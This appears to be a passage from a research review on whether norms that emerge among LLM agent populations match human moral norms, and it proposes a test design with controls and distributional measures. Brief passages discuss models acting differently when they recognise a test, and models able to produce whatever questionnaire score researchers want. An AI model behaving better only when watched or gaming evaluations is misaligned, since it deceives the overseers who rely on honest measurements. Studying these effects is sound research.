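*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that much of the agents' common behaviour came from the platform's instructions. It collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days, during which the platform changed its instruction files six times. Agents normally downloaded one of these files every 30 minutes and carried out its steps. When the platform limited what new agents could do, their average number of actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4. After it told agents not to post "just because it's been a while", daily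 posts fell by 48%, though only four days of data follow that change. An observer who didn't know about the files might have mistaken this restraint for a norm the agents had developed.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced norms on one another. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. In a much smaller sample, Manik and Wang (2026, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*) found that posts containing instructions drew a larger share of warnings than other posts, which they interpret as early norm enforcement. But they identified warnings by phrases such as "unsafe" and "don't do this", which are likely to appear in any discussion of how to run a program. They also couldn't tell whether any agent changed its behaviour after a warning. Anagnou and Salge advise measuring actions, since an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

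People may also be responsible for some of the patterns on Moltbook. Among agents with enough posts to assess, *The Moltbook Illusion* classified 54.8% as influenced by people and only 15.3% as autonomous, based on the timing of their posts.

### What makes a norm moral

Even a rule that passes all three tests may have nothing to do with ethics. The agents in the naming game chose Q, but choosing M would not have been wrong either. Norms in the broad sense include rules about how loudly to talk as well as rules against theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions two features people often associate with morality, applying to everyone and forbidding unnecessary harm, but notes that philosophers disagree about how to classify norms.

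Southwood, in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, argues that attempts to distinguish moral from conventional judgements by the form or content of a principle run into serious difficulties. He distinguishes them instead by their grounds. According to a review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, his view is that the grounds of a conventional judgement always refer to a social practice, while those of a moral judgement don't depend on one. Someone who says you should use a fork because that's how people eat here is making a conventional judgement. A practice can still matter indirectly to a moral judgement. Driving on the left is dangerous only where others drive on the right, but the reason not to endanger them doesn't depend on what drivers usually do.

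Anagnou and Salge's definition leaves out grounds, so it can identify a norm without showing that the norm is moral. This is a serious limit because punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, as the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson showed in 1992. Horiguchi and colleagues found an extreme case in language models they had prompted to be bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated and punished anyone who punished cheating.

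Some researchers would also say that a norm of any kind requires more than enforcement. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that primates follow rules backed by sanctions, such as not taking food from a dominant animal, only because they fear retaliation. On this view, a real norm is binding and general. *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* takes a middle position, in which compliance and enforcement are enough for an implicit norm, but an explicit norm also requires language.

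Anagnou and Salge deliberately leave psychology out of the definition. Language models produce behaviour differently from people, so a search for human mental capacities might miss norms that work in some other way. They prefer to detect a norm first and study its causes afterwards, an approach they take from animal research. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) give this approach some support in *Human and nonhuman norms*, where they argue that human norms, too, probably come from a wide range of mechanisms, many of them shared with other animals.

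This order is sensible for finding out whether a norm arose among agents, but a comparison with human ethics also requires knowing why the agents follow it. The second test cannot show this, because an agent that refrained from harm for moral reasons and one that had copied the habit from human text would both continue to refrain after others stopped punishing harm. Asking for reasons may not settle the matter, because a model trained on human writing can give moral reasons for almost any rule. Researchers would need a record showing that the starting model lacked the rule and that the agents had once enforced it on one another.

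## What test would show that evolved principles match human norms?

The three tests for a norm show whether agents hold one another to a rule, but people might still reject a rule that passes all three. To test whether evolved principles match human norms, researchers need to compare agents with people on wording, verdicts, conduct and whose interests count. They also need to separate the effects of selection from what the starting model already had. Published studies provide most of the methods and good evidence of how they can go wrong.

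### Predictions, populations and controls

Before evolving any population, researchers should publish how they will measure each kind of match, how close a match must be to count, and what they expect to find. A long evolutionary run produces so many rules and scores that researchers could afterwards find some support in them for almost any conclusion.

Researchers could use the distance between human groups as a standard of closeness. Agents would count as matching Kenyans, for example, if their answers were no further from Kenyans' answers than Canadians' answers are. This standard is lenient, but it is clear and doesn't require agents to be closer to a group than other people are. Researchers should compare the agents with each group separately, not with an average of the groups. If 90% of one group and 10% of another approve of an act, the average is 50%, and agents that matched it would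 be 40 points away from both groups.

The sample also has to be large. When opinion is evenly split, the approval rate in a sample of 50 people typically misses the true rate by about 7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for a sample of 400. In a small study, agents could appear to match people only because the measurement was too rough to detect a difference.

Researchers would then evolve populations under several fitness scores.

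| What the score rewards | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| success at a task, with no moral term | shows what selection produces when nobody asks for ethics |
| a group's total output, where cooperation pays | tests whether problems of cooperation lead to human norms |
| income from human customers, who can leave | tests whether people's power keeps agents considerate |
| following a norm that people wrote | checks that the measurements can detect an improvement |
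| income from misleading customers | checks that the measurements can detect a decline |

The fitness score with no moral term matters most, because a match with human norms under that score can't come from a moral goal that designers wrote into it. If the measurements don't detect a weaker match among agents selected for misleading customers, we shouldn't trust them when they find a match elsewhere.

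Each score needs many populations and several starting models. Agents in a population copy one another, so a thousand of them still amount to one result. Each population also needs three controls:

1. **The starting model.** Researchers test unevolved copies on the same days as the evolved agents.
2. **Equal training without selection.** Agents do the same tasks, receive the same feedback and make the same number of revisions, but the program never removes or copies any of them.
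3. **Random selection.** The program removes and copies as many agents as in the real run, but chooses them by lottery.

Suppose the starting model's answers differ from people's by 25 points on average. The difference is 14 points after evolution, 20 after equal training, and 21 after random selection. Evolution reduced the difference by 11 points, but only 7 of those are due to selecting on the score, because random selection also reduced it by 4. If selecting on the score had no effect, each population would have an even chance of ending up closer to people than its randomly selected counterpart. With five populations, all five would end up closer by luck in 1 of 32 experiments. With ten, all ten would do so in 1 of 1,024.

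### Do people accept the rules?

To test the wording, researchers would ask people from several cultures to rate the evolved rules, mixed with rules from the controls and from real human codes, without telling them each rule's source. Raters should see the order of priority and some cases in which the rules conflict, because Kumar's constitution might look acceptable to someone who didn't notice that its ban on attacking came last. Researchers also need to check that the questions mean the same thing to each group, which Ye and colleagues call measurement invariance.

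Raters who don't know the source of a rule can still judge it by its style, and the best evidence for this comes from moral Turing tests. In the original Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their conversation. Allen and colleagues proposed a version in which the conversation is about morality. Because a judge could identify the machine by its better answers, they then proposed a comparative version in which the judge picks the more moral of two answers.

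Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both with 286 American adults. They asked 68 students to explain why ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, were or weren't wrong, then paired the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer. Participants who didn't know a machine was involved rated GPT-4's answers higher on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. The advantage was modest. On average, participants sided with GPT-4 in about two more of the ten pairs than they did with the student.

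Once participants knew that one answer in each pair came from a machine, 80% of them identified it more than half the time. The researchers had also predicted that people would be unable to do this. About 70% cited word choice as a clue, and about as many cited length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, and the students' averaged 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style.

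Later studies have also found that people often approve of machines' moral reasoning. The Decoder reported an experiment by Dillion and colleagues in which 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) tested much older models, from the GPT-3.5 family, in *A moral Turing test*. People could tell whether a human or a machine had written an answer 64% of the time with one model and 71% with a newer one. They preferred the machines' answers in difficult personal dilemmas, but they were generally less likely to agree with an answer if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not they were right.

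Neither kind of Turing test shows that a model's principles match human norms. A model can explain well why robbery is wrong and still cheat a customer, and people could fully accept a rule that a machine obviously wrote. A model's result may also depend on its instructions. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes models that passed an ordinary Turing test when researchers gave them a persona to play, but did much worse without one.

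For evolved rules, researchers could reduce these effects by rewriting every rule in equally plain language of similar length and having people check that the meaning hasn't changed. They could also include some bad rules written eloquently and some good rules written clumsily. If raters preferred the eloquent bad rules, their approval of the evolved ones would mean little. After rating the rules, raters should guess who wrote each one, so that researchers can check how much beliefs about authorship affected the ratings.

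### The limit set by human disagreement

Researchers can put the same cases to agents and people and count how often their verdicts agree. This seems easier than comparing principles, but the count can mislead even when every answer is accurate.

Suppose 80% of people think an act is wrong and 20% think it is acceptable. Two people chosen at random agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always answers "wrong" agrees with a random person 80% of the time. The model therefore scores higher than a randomly chosen person would, even though it never gives the answer that a fifth of people hold.

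| People giving the majority answer | Two random people agree | Majority-only model agrees with a random person | Model's distance from the human split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 5 points |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 20 points |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 40 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 points |

The bias is general. If a share *p* of people give the majority answer and the model gives it a share *q* of the time, then

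agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + *q*(2*p* − 1)

A model's agreement with people rises the more often it gives the majority answer, so it scores highest by always giving that answer, even if people are split 51 to 49. If an evolutionary search used agreement as its fitness score, it would tend to eliminate minority views.

Comparing the whole distribution of answers avoids this problem. For a yes-or-no question, the distance is the difference between the shares of people and agents who say yes. With more options, researchers can use total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. But this measure treats all changes alike. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) used Wasserstein distance for political survey questions with ordered answers, because it also counts how far the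 answers have to move.

For example, in one of these questions 53.8% of people called increasing education spending a top priority and 3.9% said it should not be done, with two options in between. If a model moved 10% of all answers from "top priority" to the next option, the total variation distance would be 0.1 and the Wasserstein distance would be 0.1 steps. If it moved them to the last option, "should not be done", the total variation distance would still be 0.1, but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.3 steps.

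Contested cases matter most in such a test. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with about 32 human verdicts for each. Models' verdicts were close to people's when people largely agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the gap between models and people in the share of "acceptable" verdicts was about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.3 for a panel of several models. Even a perfect match would show a gap of about 0.1, because 32 verdicts are a small sample. The rest of the gap arose partly because models often kept giving the same answer, usually "acceptable".

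The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values accounted for 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. The people were Reddit users, who can read one another's comments, so they don't represent humanity well. But their disagreement shows how much a test would miss if it recorded only the majority verdict.

A test should also let people say they can't decide. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of choices between patients who needed a transplant, reported that training models on a small number of human decisions made them express indecision more often, but not reliably in the cases where people did.

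A population of agents can also match the human split in two different ways. In one population, 80 of 100 agents might always answer "wrong" and the other 20 always answer "acceptable". In another, every agent might answer "wrong" 80% of the time. Only the first resembles a society whose members hold different views. Asking each agent the same question several times in fresh conversations would distinguish the two, because an agent in the second population would repeat its previous answer only 68% of the time.

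### Faults in the questions

An agent's verdict may depend on morally irrelevant features of the question. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. When the researchers reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as the 150 people who took both versions. When they reversed the order of the answer options, one Qwen model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, little more than it would have kept by answering at random.

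Models may also tend towards certain answers regardless of the case. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which models tended to choose inaction and to answer "no", even when two versions of a dilemma were logically identical. If the usual human answer to most cases in a test were "no", this habit would look like moral agreement. Wording the questions so that the usual human answer is "yes" for half of them would expose the habit.

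Himmelreich offers a useful template, with seven wordings of the trolley's lever case and four of the footbridge case, each designed to test for a particular problem. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, recommend repeating each question in fresh conversations and adding versions that change only one relevant feature. An agent's verdict should stay the same when the answer options are reordered. When a relevant feature changes, such as whether the victim has consented, the verdict should change roughly as people's verdicts do.

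Agents may also have seen the cases before. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) retold the trolley problem as an air crash and found that most models' answers were inconsistent with their answers to the classic version. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested directly for memorisation of four well-known questionnaires on personality, values and morality. GPT-5 filled in a missing keyword correctly 79% of the time. When the researchers asked it to produce a particular score, it missed by an average of 0.1 points per question, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

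The evidence is weaker for the average of the 21 models tested. These models could nearly always tell which trait a question measured, but a careful reader could often do that without having seen the questionnaire. Their attempts to recall the questions were no closer to the originals than a simple definition of the trait. Even so, a model that can produce any score on request could easily give the answers it predicts researchers want.

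New cases are the best protection against memorised answers. Russo and colleagues rewrote their forum posts and kept only the 7.2% that a model never recognised as coming from the forum. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) used 12 scenarios based on an unpublished collection and removed morally loaded words that might have suggested an answer. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) avoided classic dilemmas because they are likely to appear in training data. An evolutionary test should use cases that are new to the starting model and to any model that rewrites the rules, and that the agents did not encounter during evolution.

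Researchers should test the principles on whole topics left out of training, such as privacy or the treatment of animals, and not just on new questions about the same topics. Jo trained a small Llama model to reproduce people's survey answers, and the average distance between its answers and theirs on unseen questions fell from 0.22 to 0.13. How well this improvement carried over to other topics depended on how closely the topics were related.

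### Conduct that costs something

A model's self-reports are a poor guide to its behavior. In the study by Jung and colleagues, models that scored lower on the sexism and racism questionnaires tended to show more of these biases in practical tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low on sexism but wrote reference letters that praised women for being warm and generous. The researchers used only one task for each bias, so other tasks might give different results.

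These questionnaires were written for people, which could explain why they predict so little about models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote a questionnaire about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too often. People then rated samples of the models' actual answers. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.09 with these ratings. Noise in the ratings can't explain such a low figure, since correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were possible even with the noise. Most of the traits concerned style and caution, but there is little reason to expect self-reports about honesty to be more reliable.

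A test of conduct should put agents in situations where they lose something by doing the right thing, and have people play the same games for real money. Researchers could vary how much a player loses by keeping a promise, from nothing to half of their earnings, and compare how large the loss must be before agents and people start to break promises. Agents should stand to lose whatever determined which of them were copied during evolution, because they may have learned to care about that and not about unfamiliar points.

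*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) offers a further check. In people, certain values tend to correlate with certain kinds of behaviour, such as giving to particular charities. Yehudai and colleagues instructed models to hold various values, then measured how closely the models' correlations resembled the human ones. Researchers could do the same with evolved agents, using actual conduct in place of questionnaire answers, but only if the agents in a population still differed from one another.

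To test whose interests agents count, researchers could give them the same request for help from a fellow agent, from a person who can reward them, and from a person who can't. People also favour their own groups, so agents could match human norms without treating everyone equally. But if people gave a stranger 60% of what they gave a member of their group, and agents gave a human stranger 10% of what they gave another agent, the agents would be much more partial than people.

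Agents might also behave better because they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Given one of each, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models contain information about being tested, but not that they use it. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' own values biased their answers much less when researchers told them that a prompt was part of an evaluation. Most models showed few signs of suspecting a test unless someone told them.

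Researchers could hide moral choices in ordinary tasks and tell the agents about the test in a random half of the trials. If agents were honest 90% of the time when they knew about the test and 60% when they didn't, 60% would be the better estimate of their normal conduct.

### Who scores the answers?

A full test would produce more behavior than people could read, so researchers might use language models to score it. Contreras found that three model judges and human raters agreed moderately well about how models behave, with an average correlation of 0.51. But the judges' ratings of wordiness followed the word count much more closely than people's ratings did (0.87 against 0.44). Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, a general measure of being a good assistant, correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. With 25 models, chance could explain part of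 this difference, but it is still a reason not to treat an agent's agreement with a model judge as evidence that it agrees with people.

Human disagreement can also hide a judge's mistakes, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) notes, citing earlier work. Suppose everyone agrees on half the cases and people are evenly split on the other half. Any verdict on a split case agrees with a random person half the time, so a judge that gets 10% of the clear cases wrong loses only 5 percentage points of overall agreement. Researchers should report clear and contested cases separately. They should also check whether the judge is consistently harsher or more lenient than people, which a high correlation can conceal.

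People should therefore rate a random sample of conduct from every population and control, and the main conclusions should rest on those ratings. Model judges could rate the rest if their ratings matched people's on that sample. The match should also hold for the evolved agents, because a judge that works well on ordinary models might misread agents that have developed unusual ways of writing.

### Reading the results

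The strongest evidence for a match would come from populations selected with no moral term in the score. On all four measures, and with several starting models, they would have to end up closer to people than both the randomly selected populations and the copies given equal training. They would also have to differ from people by no more than a limit set in advance from the differences between human groups, and treat people who couldn't reward them about as well as human players did. Such a result would support the view that selection itself leads towards human norms.

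If populations moved closer to human norms only when the score rewarded a norm that people had written, this would show that designers can steer evolution, but not that evolution finds human norms unaided. Likewise, if agents treated people well only when customers could leave, the match would depend on people remaining able to leave.

The clearest evidence against a match would be selected populations moving further from human norms than randomly selected ones did. It would also count against a match if agents still stated acceptable rules and gave acceptable verdicts, but no longer followed those norms when doing so put them at a disadvantage. So would a population becoming more honest among its own members but less honest towards people, however well its members cooperated. If populations facing the same problem settled on very different rules, some might match human norms, but selection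 would not be a reliable way to produce the match.

Some results would not show whether selection brings agents closer to human norms. If selected and randomly selected populations were equally close to people, the agreement could have come from the starting model or the rewriting. High ratings for well-written rules, without evidence of how the agents behave, and high agreement on cases where nearly everyone gives the same answer would also be inconclusive. If the measurements failed to detect the decline in agents selected for misleading customers, the researchers would have to improve the measurements before drawing any conclusion.

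A population that started with norms close to people's and kept them through hundreds of rounds would be harder to interpret. It would not have arrived at those norms by evolving. But if selection had rewarded breaking them, and matched populations under random selection had drifted away from them, something in the agents or their society was probably preserving them.
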